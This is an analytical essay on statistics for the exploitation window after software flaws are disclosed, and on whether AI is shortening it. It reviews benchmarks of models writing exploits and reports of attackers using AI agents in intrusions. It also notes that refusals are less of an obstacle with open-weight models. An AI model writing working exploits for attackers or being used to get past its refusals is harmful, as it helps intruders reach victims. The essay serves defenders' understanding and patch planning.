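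Other studies measure when exploits are published or how long they take to build, rather than when attacks occur. Unit 42's *State of Exploit Development*, from 2020, matched 11,079 public exploits to CVEs and counted the days from the fix to the exploit's publication. The average was 37 days, and 14% of the exploits appeared before the fix. Laboratory tests measure the time from when a person or model starts work to when the exploit runs. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* considered this development time separately in 2017, and Carlini and colleagues later reported that a model had built a Linux exploit in half a day. Development time leaves out the days before an attacker takes an interest in the flaw, so it is closer to a minimum for the exploitation window than to an estimate of it.

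The table applies these counts to the flaw in the retailer's web server, assuming that the published exploit took ten hours to write and that CISA listed the flaw on day 16.

| Measure | Start | End | Flaws included | Retailer's flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's time to exploit | Release of the fix | First known attack | Exploited flaws, including zero-days | 9 days |
| Rapid7's time to listing | Publication of the flaw | CISA lists the flaw | New, severe flaws that attackers exploited | 16 days |
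| VulnCheck's share | Publication of the CVE | First evidence of an attack | Flaws of any age, newly known to be exploited | Not exploited by publication |
| Time to public exploit | Release of the fix | Publication of an exploit | Flaws with a public exploit, attacked or not | 5 days |
| Laboratory time | Work begins | The exploit runs | Flaws chosen for the test | 10 hours |

Another Mandiant figure that often appears beside these measures the time between a break-in and the handover of access to a second criminal group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the 22 seconds to the first group increasingly installing the second group's tools during the break-in. This count starts once the attacker is inside, so it doesn't show whether the exploitation window has shortened. It also isn't the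 entry-to-control time, because the second group may still have to take over the network.

### Seventy days in seven years

Mandiant's average has fallen in every period it has published.

| Period | Mean time to exploit | Exploited flaws studied | Share attacked before a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 60 | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | – | 61% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 246 | 62% |
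| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – | – |

The figures up to 2022 come from Duo, except for the sample in the first row, which comes from Metrick and colleagues and may not exactly match the set behind the 63-day mean. The 2023 figures come from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The last two means come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), which reports the 63-day mean for 2018 alone.

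A mean like this depends heavily on a few extreme cases, and zero-days that stay unfixed are the hardest to handle. Seven of the flaws from 2021 and 2022 still had no fix date to count from, so Mandiant treated each as fixed on 31 December of its year. Duo reports that without this assumption the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32. Seven flaws out of 246 could therefore move the mean by 12 days, which works out at about 420 days for each of the seven.

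*Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) also leaves out some flaws that may never be fixed, because Mandiant's definition of a zero-day excludes products that their makers no longer support. Kutscher gives the −7 for 2025 as an estimate and doesn't explain how Google treated unfixed flaws that year. The drop from −1 to −7 is half as large as the change the cap made in 2021–22.

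Kutscher takes the negative mean to show that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". This is true, but it was also true in 2018–19, when attackers used 58% of the sampled flaws before a fix existed. The median was therefore already negative, but some of the other attacks came so late that the mean was 63 days.

### How a mean can turn negative

Suppose that attackers exploit five flaws in one year. They use four of them 10 days after the fix and the fifth, a zero-day, 30 days before its fix. The mean time to exploit is

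(4 × 10 − 1 × 30) / 5 = +2 days.

The next year they treat n-days exactly as before but use two more such zero-days:

(4 × 10 − 3 × 30) / 7 ≈ −7 days.

The mean has dropped by nine days and turned negative, yet nothing has changed for anyone waiting to patch the four n-days. They still have 10 days. (The match with Google's estimate for 2025 is a coincidence of the invented numbers.)

More generally, if *s* is the share of zero-days, *Z* their mean time and *N* the mean time for n-days, then

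mean time to exploit = *s* × *Z* + (1 − *s*) × *N*.

The measured window shortens if attackers use more zero-days, use them for longer before a fix arrives, or exploit n-days sooner. Only the last gives owners less time to install a fix. More zero-day attacks are also harmful, but owners can't respond to them by patching faster.

A median doesn't solve the problem. In the example, it stays at 10 days in both years because most of the vulnerabilities are still n-days. With two more zero-days, it would jump to −30 days. Reporting zero-days and n-days separately is safer, and Mandiant has published enough detail to do this for some years.

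| Period | Mean, all exploited flaws | n-days studied | n-days attacked within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | about 25 | about 64% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 93 | 31% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 41 | 56% |

The counts published by Metrick and colleagues imply that attackers used 42% of all 60 flaws after the fix, and 27% within a month of it. Attacks on these n-days (flaws exploited after a fix is available) did not steadily speed up. The share attacked within a month fell by half between the first two periods, while the overall mean time to exploitation also fell by half, and the share attacked within a week was about 29% in both 2018–19 and 2023. The samples are small enough that a handful of flaws could shift any of these percentages, but they don't support the idea that defenders lost two months of patching time.

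Late attacks explain much of the difference. Attackers first used 23 of the n-days from 2021–22 more than six months after disclosure, which added at least 17 days to that period's mean of 32. Only two n-days from 2023 took that long, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024). *Mandiant* describes n-day attacks as getting faster, and they were faster than in 2021–22. But Mandiant's researchers had thought that n-day times "may have grown slightly" in 2021–22, when the mean was falling.

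### Evidence that arrives late

Mandiant may have found few late attacks in its 2023 sample partly because it looked too soon after the flaws were disclosed. Its 2018–19 sample included flaws that attackers first used many years after the fix, two of them with identifiers from 2010 and 2012. The 2023 sample contained only flaws disclosed that year, and Mandiant published the results in October 2024, so the sample could not have included a delay of two years or more.

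Measuring too soon after disclosure can make exploitation seem to be speeding up when it isn't. Suppose attackers always exploit half of their n-days 10 days after disclosure and the other half after 400. An analyst who checks within a year of disclosure finds only the first half and reports a mean of 10 days. Checking the same flaws two years later gives a mean of 205 days. If the analyst compares this year's flaws with ones disclosed more than 400 days ago, attackers will always seem to have become much faster recently.

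Counts of zero-days also change after the year ends. In *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, Stone and Sadowski (2024) gave Google's total for 2023 as 97. A year later, SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* gave it as 98, and Charrier and colleagues now put it at 100. They also raised the 2024 total from 75 to 78. These corrections are small, but each added zero-day adds another negative number to the average.

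Better detection can also make the measured window shorter. If investigators find traces of an earlier attack, the date of the first known attack moves back, and an apparent n-day can become a zero-day. Help Net Security and CPO Magazine both mention improved detection as a possible reason for the jump in zero-days in 2023. Attackers may have used as many before, but fewer were noticed. Many reports date the first attack only to a month or a quarter, so some of Mandiant's dates are estimates.

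Rapid7's measure has a different weakness, because it ends when CISA adds a flaw to its KEV list, often well after the attack. Garrity writes that VulnCheck had evidence earlier than CISA in most cases in 2025, sometimes by months or years. The median time to a KEV listing fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), so a minority of flaws still took much longer than the rest. Both may have fallen because attackers became faster, investigators reported attacks sooner, or CISA listed the flaws sooner.

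Rapid7's 5.0 days and Mandiant's five days for 2023 measure different things. Rapid7's figure is the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its listing by CISA, while Mandiant's is the mean time from the fix to the attack and includes negative values. If CISA lists a zero-day on the day it is published, Rapid7 counts it as zero days, however long attackers had been using it.

The newest Rapid7 figures cover the third quarter of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation, based on 43 severe flaws. If the other 29% took more than a week, the 71% would have to average less than a day and a half to give a true mean of three days, unless some values were negative. The "average" may therefore be a median. Rapid7 had found that attackers used half of the flaws it studied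 from 2022 within a week, so 71% would be a clear increase if the two samples are comparable.

### Two VulnCheck figures that disagree

VulnCheck's list is the largest of these sources, and its two main statistics support opposite conclusions about whether attackers are getting faster. The share of flaws exploited by the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, then fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). By that measure, attackers became slightly slower. But the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests that they became much faster.

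The full breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) helps to reconcile the two.

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day the CVE came out | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| All exploited flaws | 884 | 495 |

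Attackers had used 38% of the exploited flaws within a month of publication in 2025, and 39% in the first half of 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were more than a year old. For an owner who patches within a month, the chance that an exploited flaw would be attacked in that time was about the same in both periods. But a larger share of those attacks came after publication in 2026, when an owner may be able to respond.

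The starting date is also imperfect. Garrity notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that a flaw exploited on the day its CVE is published is not always a zero-day. The vendor may have announced the flaw and released a fix earlier.

Some flaws get a CVE only because they were attacked. VulnCheck published the CVEs for 81 of the 884 flaws on its 2025 list, including some in security cameras whose makers rarely report flaws. If attackers had used all 81 by the day of publication, leaving them out would lower the 2025 share from 29% to 22%. The true effect is probably smaller, but a company can raise this figure by assigning CVEs to more of the flaws it sees attacked.

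### The flaws that nobody attacks

All of these attack statistics cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they don't give the chance that a new flaw will be attacked. That chance is low. Garrity puts the share of flaws exploited at 1.4% for the first half of 2026.

Even this share needs careful interpretation, because VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in a period by the number of CVEs published in that period, and the two groups only partly overlap. In 2025, fewer than half of the newly exploited flaws had identifiers from that year, according to VulnCheck (2026). The company also tracked the 2025 CVEs and found that attackers had exploited 1% of them by the end of the year. That figure will rise as attackers exploit more of them.

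VulnCheck's ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023, so it has roughly halved. Attackers have been exploiting more flaws, but the number of published CVEs has grown faster. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%.

The ratio implies that about 35,000 CVEs came out in that half-year. Garrity counts roughly 200 that attackers used within 31 days, in line with earlier groups. A randomly chosen CVE thus had about a 1 in 175 chance of being used in an attack somewhere in the world within its first month. Some flaws are much more likely to be attacked than others. Of the 43 flaws in Rapid7's latest quarter, 34 could be exploited without a login or any action by a user.

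The number of exploited flaws also depends on who is counting. For 2025, Google counted 127 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), Rapid7 counted 146 severe, newly disclosed ones, CISA listed 245, and VulnCheck listed 884. Shorter lists tend to contain better-known products and more serious attacks, so an average from one may not apply to the obscure website plugins that make up much of a longer list.

### When the fall happened

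Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell by 70 days between its first figure and its estimate for 2025. It had already fallen to 32 days by 2021–22, before language models were of much use to attackers, and by 2023 it had fallen by 58 days in total. No model completed The Last Ones until Mythos Preview in 2026, so all the published figures predate models that could reliably chain weaknesses across a network.

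A model can help write a single exploit without being able to chain vulnerabilities, so AI may still have contributed to the last few days of the decline. Kutscher, summarizing Mandiant's investigations, doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Any effect of models that can chain would have to appear in data from 2026, which so far consists of half a year of VulnCheck's list, a few quarters from Rapid7 and Google's counts to the end of August.

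## Whether AI is what shortens the window

The argument that AI shortens the exploitation window combines four claims:

- Models turn a fix or a security advisory into a working exploit faster than people can.
- Writing the exploit was what held attackers back.
- Attackers now use models to write exploits.
- Defenders are not speeding up as much.

If the claims about exploits are all true, first attacks come sooner. The window ends with the first attack anywhere, so the claim about defenders has no bearing on its length. But how quickly owners install the fix determines how much harm a shorter window does.

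Tests provide good evidence for the claim about models' skill. The claim that exploit writing held attackers back is the weakest of the four, and the argument fails without it.

### How well models write exploits for known flaws

In many tests, a model has to produce a proof of concept, which *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes as showing how to trigger a flaw in a controlled setting. A proof of concept may just crash a program, and an intruder usually needs much more than a crash.

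*FORGE* (2026), a paper on a multi-agent system, lists several early exploitation scores, which varied widely. Agents using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 published flaws when given descriptions of them. On CVE-Bench, a collection of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best result was 13%. PoCGen succeeded on 77% of a selected set of flaws in ready-made JavaScript components called npm packages. The tests used different flaws and gave the systems different kinds of help, so none of these scores can be generalized to all n-days.

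In the largest of these tests, a 2025 system called CVE-Genie reproduced about 51% of 841 CVEs at $2.77 each. *FORGE* breaks down 360 of the roughly 410 failures. CVE-Genie couldn't set up the vulnerable software in 110 cases, ran out of time or money in 198, and hit other technical errors in 52. An attacker can spend more, and victims have already set the software up. A determined attacker could therefore probably have reproduced more than 51% of the flaws, although the share that would have let the attacker in may be lower than 51%.

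Tests in 2026 moved on to complete attacks on well-protected software. Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for more than half of the 40 known Linux flaws it picked. Two of these exploits each took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. The model also turned 8 of 21 Windows patches into complete attacks.

The Windows test is closest to what an attacker does on the day a fix comes out, because the model started from the patches. An attacker can try every patch and use whichever exploits work, so a 38% success rate is useful to them even though it would be poor for a defender's tool.

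Attackers no longer need a restricted model for such work. *SoK* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026, developed complete exploits for browser-engine flaws at a rate close to Mythos Preview's. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* notes that models often refuse to write exploits, which lowers their effective success rate. Refusals are much less of an obstacle with an open-weight model.

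These results show that models can write exploits quickly and cheaply. To measure how much faster they are than people, researchers would also have to time skilled people on the same flaws, with and without a model.

### What attackers were waiting for

An exploitation window includes the wait before an attacker starts work on a flaw, the time spent writing the exploit, and the time needed to reach a victim. A model that only writes exploits shortens only the writing. If writing takes up a share *f* of the window and a model makes it *k* times faster, then

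new window = old window × (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

Suppose a window lasts 10 days and a model makes writing the exploit ten times faster. The window shrinks to 2.8 days if the writing originally took eight days, but only to 9.1 days if it took one.

The PaperCut campaign is a rare case in which investigators know when the intruder began work. The intruder started about four days after the advisory, and the work then took under four hours. Most of the delay therefore came from when the intruder turned to the vulnerability rather than from a lack of skill.

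But the case only shows what limits an attacker who uses AI. The intruder already had a model, and nobody knows how long the work would have taken without it, so we can't tell what limited attackers before AI. If the work would have taken two weeks, AI cut the delay from 18 days to 4, but if it would have taken one day, AI cut the delay only from 5 days to 4.

Attackers usually need little time to reach a victim. In a summary of its yearly security report, Microsoft (2026) gives a median of 5.3 hours from when a container (a packaged program running on a server) starts to the first attempt to exploit it. Attackers run programs that scan the internet continuously, so they can find targets for a new exploit the same day.

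There is also evidence that a shortage of exploits was not the main constraint. By 2020, Unit 42 had matched three times as many public exploits to CVEs as there are CVEs with evidence of attacks in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's 2026 data. Some flaws have several public exploits, some exploits barely work, and many attacks go unrecorded. Even so, many flaws must have had a public exploit that apparently nobody used.

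Attackers also keep using old vulnerabilities that still work. DIGIT's *Microsoft Reveals How Quickly AI Is Weaponising Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 58% of Microsoft's detections for five leading CVEs involved a single flaw from 2020. An attacker who can still break in through an old flaw has little reason to rush to exploit a newly patched one.

The best-resourced groups could already try to exploit a flaw they cared about within hours of its disclosure. CJ Moses, who writes about threats for Amazon, describes such attempts against React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web programming tool that was disclosed on 3 December 2025. Moses links the attacks to China. AI could do little to shorten the window for a flaw like this one.

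The claim about exploit writing is more convincing when it is about the number of attackers rather than their speed. The window ends when the first attacker strikes. Suppose that each capable attacker takes 40 days on average to exploit a given flaw, acting independently and with the same chance each day until they do. The first attack then comes after 8 days on average with five attackers, and after 2 days with twenty. If models let fifteen more people write exploits, raising the number from five to twenty, the average window shrinks by six days even though nobody works faster.

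A model can also handle the wait before the work starts, as in exploit_agent, a system Google found in November. Automating the start would have saved the PaperCut intruder about four days, many times longer than the work itself took.

### What Google counted in 2026

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) examines records of disclosures and attacks for effects of AI. Greig reports that disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

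| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 in the year | 141 from January to August |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | about 8 | 22 in August |

The monthly rate of exploited flaws was therefore about two-thirds higher than in 2025. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, which must be based on a different comparison.

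Google attributes the growth to the fast use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". That is what one would expect if models were helping attackers turn patches into exploits. August's count of 22 zero-days fits Google's explanation less well, because it is nearly three times the earlier monthly average. But one campaign can use several zero-days at once, so a single month is weak evidence of a trend.

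Google is more cautious about what attackers do with AI, writing that "it is possible" that they find it easier or more efficient to have models compare software versions, patches and advisories than to look for new zero-days. This is a hypothesis to explain the measured counts.

The counts also measure how many flaws attackers used but not how soon they used them. If attackers use a constant share of all flaws after a constant delay, doubling the number of disclosures doubles the number of exploited flaws without changing the window. According to Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), 2026 was on track for roughly twice as many CVEs as 2025. The number of exploited flaws grew no faster than that, so Google's count could have grown without attackers becoming any better.

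Google's main example shows how AI can increase attacks without any attacker using it. An agent built by the security company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software by itself. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers may have written their exploits by hand, but without this defensive use of AI they might not have learned of the flaw for years.

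There is now plenty of direct evidence that attackers use agents. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) describes spies and criminals adopting multi-agent systems to speed up multi-stage intrusions. Moses reports that between 3 October and 5 November, attackers' ARTEX agents sent requests containing notes from the agents' own campaigns to MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoy systems. In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. However, agents affect the exploitation window only when they write exploits, not when they scan for targets or try passwords, and there are few public cases of agents writing exploits.

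The clearest cases, the PaperCut campaign and the server running exploit_agent, came to light after June, so they can't explain why VulnCheck's median fell in the first half of the year. Earlier use may have gone unnoticed, since it's seldom possible to tell from a finished exploit how its author wrote it. In its yearly report, which runs to June 2026, Microsoft still described the volume of AI-directed attacks as low.

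### The PHP flaws

Hundreds of supposed exploits for the two PHP flaws of October 2026, known together as PHP2Shell, appeared within days of the patches, and many were probably written by AI. The dates make this a less clear example of AI outrunning defenders than it first appears. The table combines Moses's account with GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026).

| Date | Event | Time from disclosure |
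|---|---|---|
| 12 October | The PHP project reserves the CVE numbers | 9 days before |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy records an attempt to exploit the flaws | 4 days before |
| 21 October, 08:36 UTC | GreyNoise's earliest record of related activity | 5 hours before |
| 21 October, 13:48 UTC | The first CVE record becomes public | – |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to the KEV catalogue | 5 days after |
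| 28 October | GreyNoise sees an exploit succeed for the first time, on one of its decoys | 7 days after |

The attempt on 17 October came while the flaws were under embargo, meaning that the people who knew about them had agreed to keep them secret until a fix was ready. The attacker therefore can't have developed the exploit from the published patch, which is the route that most of the argument about AI relies on. The timing alone doesn't show whether the attacker learned of the flaws through a leak, bought the information, or found the flaws independently, perhaps with a model.

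*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches and that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. A week later, GreyNoise had recorded more than 209,000 attempts against its decoys and confirmed that two had succeeded, both from the same address. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* fits these numbers if "attacks" means successful ones.

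The exploitation window for these flaws is therefore −4 days if any attempt counts as an attack, and about +7 days if only successful attacks count, starting with the first that GreyNoise reported. Rapid7's method would give 5 days. AI may well have produced most of the attempts that followed the patches, but by the first measure exploitation had already begun, and by the second most of those attempts had no effect.

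### Microsoft's 24 hours

According to Microsoft's summary, the median time from "discovery in the wild" to weaponisation (having an exploit ready for use in attacks) is below 24 hours, and the time from disclosure to exploitation has shrunk to single-digit days.

The 24-hour figure got more attention, but the figure of single-digit days is closer to the exploitation window, because an exploit can be ready within a day and still go unused for a week, as the PaperCut case suggests. It is unclear when the count of days starts. Discovering a flaw "in the wild" usually means catching attackers using it, and by then an exploit already exists. Microsoft presumably means something else, but neither its summary nor DIGIT's account defines the term.

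The 24-hour figure can't show a change, let alone its cause, without a figure for earlier years that uses the same definition. Microsoft also notes that CISA added more than 110 flaws to its KEV catalogue between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure. Rapid7 found that attackers had already exploited half of the 2022 flaws it studied within a week.

### Are defenders speeding up?

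Organisations can take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems, according to DIGIT's account of Microsoft's report. DIGIT compares this with the 24 hours and describes a widening opportunity for attackers. The length of that opportunity is an owner's exposure time minus the exploitation window. Subtracting the 24 hours from the 30 to 60 days doesn't give it, because the two periods start from different events.

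The table shows how many days a system remains exposed to an actively exploited flaw if the first attack comes on day 5, and if AI brings that attack forward to day 1.

| Owner installs the fix on | First attack on day 5 | First attack on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 0 days | 2 days |
| Day 10 | 5 days | 9 days |
| Day 30 | 25 days | 29 days |
| Day 60 | 55 days | 59 days |

A shorter window most affects owners who patch quickly, because they used to finish before the attacks began. An owner who takes 60 days to patch was already exposed for 55 of them, so four more days of exposure make little difference. A faster exploit does not affect owners who have still not fixed the flaw from 2020.

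AI helps defenders with part of the work. *SoK* reports that since October 2025, agents such as Google's CodeMender have written fixes and checked that they remove the cause of a flaw without breaking anything else. On one set of real fixes, a model judging patches agreed with a careful human reader 85% of the time. These tools help the people who make software, but the system's owner still has to install the fix, often after testing it and scheduling downtime.

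Faster fixing also gives teams more patches to install. If a team can install 100 a month and 200 arrive each month, it will have a backlog of 600 after six months. Microsoft expects the number of known but unpatched flaws to rise sharply for several years before it declines. Its red team also points out that each patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

The claim that defenders lag behind attackers is therefore well supported. But it would be true without AI, because owners who need a month or two to fix vulnerabilities have been slower than attackers for as long as anyone has measured both.

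### Explanations that don't need AI attackers

A rise in the number of disclosed flaws can make attackers look faster even if they treat each flaw as before. Suppose attackers start using 0.5% of each year's flaws within a month of disclosure, and another 0.5% a year later. With 40,000 new flaws every year, they start using 200 new ones and 200 old ones annually, so half of the newly exploited flaws are less than a month old. If disclosures jump to 80,000, they start using 400 new ones that year but still only 200 old ones. Two-thirds are then less than a month old, and the median age falls below a month. Once disclosures level off, the share returns to half.

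VulnCheck's list moved partly in this direction in the first half of 2026, when the share of old flaws fell but the share attacked within a month hardly changed. The kinds of flaws being found may matter too. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that flaws found by AI more often let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, which is what most intruders want. If new flaws are more attractive on average, attackers will use them sooner even if they are no more skilled.

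This explanation partly involves AI, since AI now finds many of the flaws. But the growth in disclosures began before capable models existed. Greig cites a US government figure that yearly CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025.

More buyers for zero-days would lower the average time to exploit, even if attackers used n-days no sooner. Governments and spyware companies pay for zero-days, and a developer can sell the same exploit to several of them, so more buyers would mean more attacks before a fix. Google's yearly totals don't show such an increase, since it counted fewer zero-days in 2025 than in 2023. The zero-day share of exploited flaws also barely changed, from 70% in Mandiant's sample for 2023 to about 71% based on Google's totals for 2025. The 22 zero-days in August 2026 would fit either a growing market or AI-assisted discovery equally well.

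Groups can also share exploits without buying them, as Charrier and colleagues found among Chinese state-linked groups. Google expects that trend to continue.

**Better detection.** Without Amazon's decoy, the earliest known activity in the PHP case would be GreyNoise's record from the morning of the disclosure, and the measured window would be about −5 hours instead of −4 days. GreyNoise's published data on these flaws begin on 21 October, so they couldn't have shown anything earlier. In 2025, the same network of decoys caught attempts on a Citrix flaw before it was public, according to AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*. If companies keep adding sensors, the first recorded attacks will keep getting earlier, whether or not attackers actually start sooner.

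Most of the fall in Mandiant's average had happened by 2023, too early for language models to explain much of it. The technique of comparing software before and after a patch is also older than these models. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of how well agents can reproduce known Linux flaws, cites a 2009 hacking conference talk on the technique and ways to make it harder.

The older trend best explains most of the fall in the exploitation window up to 2025. For 2026, the strongest alternative to AI as an explanation is the growth in disclosures, which has roughly the right size and timing to account for the number of exploited flaws. That growth doesn't explain PaperCut, where an attacker demonstrably used a model to get from an advisory to a working exploit in an afternoon. AI is probably shortening the window for some flaws, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how many or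 by how much.

### What chaining adds

Faster exploit writing brings forward the first attack on a flaw, while chaining mainly shortens the time between an attacker's entry and gaining control. Microsoft, however, has written that models can "chain multiple lower-severity issues into working end-to-end exploits", and that this and related abilities shorten the window between discovery and exploitation.

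Most of what Microsoft reports about speed in real attacks concerns what happens after entry. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that AI has cut the time attackers need to find passwords, move between machines and take data from days to minutes. On its web page for the same report, Microsoft says parts of an attack went from days to seconds. Neither figure is a measured average, and the difference between minutes and seconds would matter a great deal to defenders. Microsoft's summary also describes a criminal group it calls Storm-1175, which went from breaking in through a web-facing system to releasing ransomware in as little as 24 hours.

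Microsoft's researchers add that none of these methods are new. Microsoft's team of test attackers says AI sharply reduces the effort needed to find and use existing attack paths, and blames those paths on "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". The retailer's service account, with its rights over the whole database, is an example.

Chaining also makes minor weaknesses worth an attacker's time, which could lengthen the measured window. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year, each 5 days after the fix, for a mean of 5 days. Agents then find a use for one more, a medium-rated flaw fixed three years ago that nobody had attacked because it was useless alone. The mean rises to 104 days, which makes attackers look much slower, although every owner who skipped the old fix is now in more danger.

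The statistic excludes misconfigurations. Moses describes a Russian state campaign in which poorly configured devices at the edge of customers' networks became the main way in, while the use of software flaws declined.

Chaining could shorten the window itself for flaws that are of little use without a second one, as is the case for some flaws in browsers and phones. If a model can find the second flaw among those already known, the first attack can come days after disclosure instead of never. Chaining may also make a flaw that gives initial access more valuable, which would give attackers a reason to start work sooner. Both effects are plausible, but no published figure isolates either.

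### Data that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, which better data could reveal.

| Cause | n-days of the same kind, from fix to first attack | Share of exploited flaws attacked before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Models write exploits faster | Shorter, with a break when capable models appear | Little change |
| More disclosures | No change | Little change |
| More buyers of zero-days | No change | Higher |
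| Better detection | Appears shorter where sensors are new | Appears higher |
| Older trend | Shorter, but with no break | Depends on the attackers |

Mandiant or VulnCheck could test several of these predictions by separating n-days from zero-days, grouping flaws by the date of the fix, and following each group for the same length of time. This would remove the effect of rising disclosures, and the bias toward short times that comes from measuring recent flaws before slower exploits have appeared. Amazon and GreyNoise could rule out better detection as an explanation by counting only attacks on decoys they have run unchanged for years.

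Analysts could estimate AI's effect on exploit writing by comparing the time to exploit for open-source software with that for commercial software that ships only as compiled code. In Unit 42's tests, frontier models were much stronger on source code than on compiled code, so if models are driving the change, the time to exploit should fall more for open-source flaws. Suppose the time fell from 10 days to 4 for open-source software and from 12 days to 10 for commercial software. Two days of the open-source drop could come from a general trend affecting both, and the other four would be a rough estimate of the models' effect. The comparison would become less useful as models improved on compiled code, and Anthropic's results on Windows patches suggest that they have begun to improve.

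The most informative record would be the hour when an attacker began work, because it would separate the delay before starting from the time spent writing the exploit. Investigators have it for PaperCut only because the intruder left a folder open to the internet, and the operator of exploit_agent also left a server exposed. More such records would help, but they will come mainly from careless attackers, who may not be the fastest.

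## Patch deadlines and secrecy before disclosure

Many organisations allow a fixed number of days, often 7, 14 or 30, to install a security fix, assuming that most attacks will come after that. Software developers who keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix assume that nobody else will find it first.

### Deadlines and first attacks

Patching within a month of publication is still soon enough to beat the first attack on most of the flaws that attackers use. In VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026, 61% of the newly exploited flaws had no known attack until more than 31 days after publication. Another 23% were attacked on or before the day of publication, too early for any patch deadline to help. For the remaining 15% or so, an owner who normally takes a month to patch could have beaten the first attack by patching sooner.

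But the first attack usually hits somebody else, and an owner mainly needs to know when attackers will reach its own systems. In the PaperCut and PHP cases, a two-week deadline would have been too long. The table shows when an owner would have finished patching.

| Fix installed after | PaperCut, fixed on 27 August | PHP, fixed on 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 30 August, the day before the campaign began | 24 October, before GreyNoise saw an exploit succeed |
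| 5 days | 1 September, the day of the full launch | 26 October, before GreyNoise saw an exploit succeed |
| 7 days | 3 September, after the last new takeover | 28 October, the day GreyNoise first saw one succeed |
| 14 days | 10 September | 4 November |
| 30 days | 26 September | 20 November |
| 43 days | 9 October | 3 December |

Even a three-day patching deadline would not have stopped the attempt to exploit PHP that Amazon's decoy recorded, because the attempt came four days before the fix. Investigators studied these cases because they were serious, so the cases are a poor guide to the typical flaw.

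The last row shows the median time that organisations took to patch, which rose from 32 days to 43. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, takes the figure from the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue. If three-quarters of the flaws stayed at least partly open, the median for all of them can't be 43 days. The figure therefore probably covers only completed fixes, and the typical wait is longer.

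About 31% of the breaches in Verizon's report began with an exploited vulnerability. Faster patching can't stop the other 69% from starting, although it may block an intruder's later steps.

### What regulators changed in 2026

On 10 June, CISA replaced its patching rules for US civilian agencies. Under the old rules, it usually gave them 14 to 21 days to fix a flaw in the KEV catalogue, according to 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) instead sets the deadline by four questions:

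- Can outsiders reach the system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give total control of the system, or only partial control?

Agencies have three days, including weekends, to fix a flaw if it is in the catalogue, outsiders can reach the affected system, and an attacker can either automate the exploit or gain total control. For other combinations of these conditions, the deadline is 14 days, 60 days or, for the least urgent, the system's next major upgrade. Agencies must adopt these deadlines by 7 December. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its matching rules.

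CISA's stated reason is that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react". The cautious wording is appropriate because the published figures provide little information about AI's effect.

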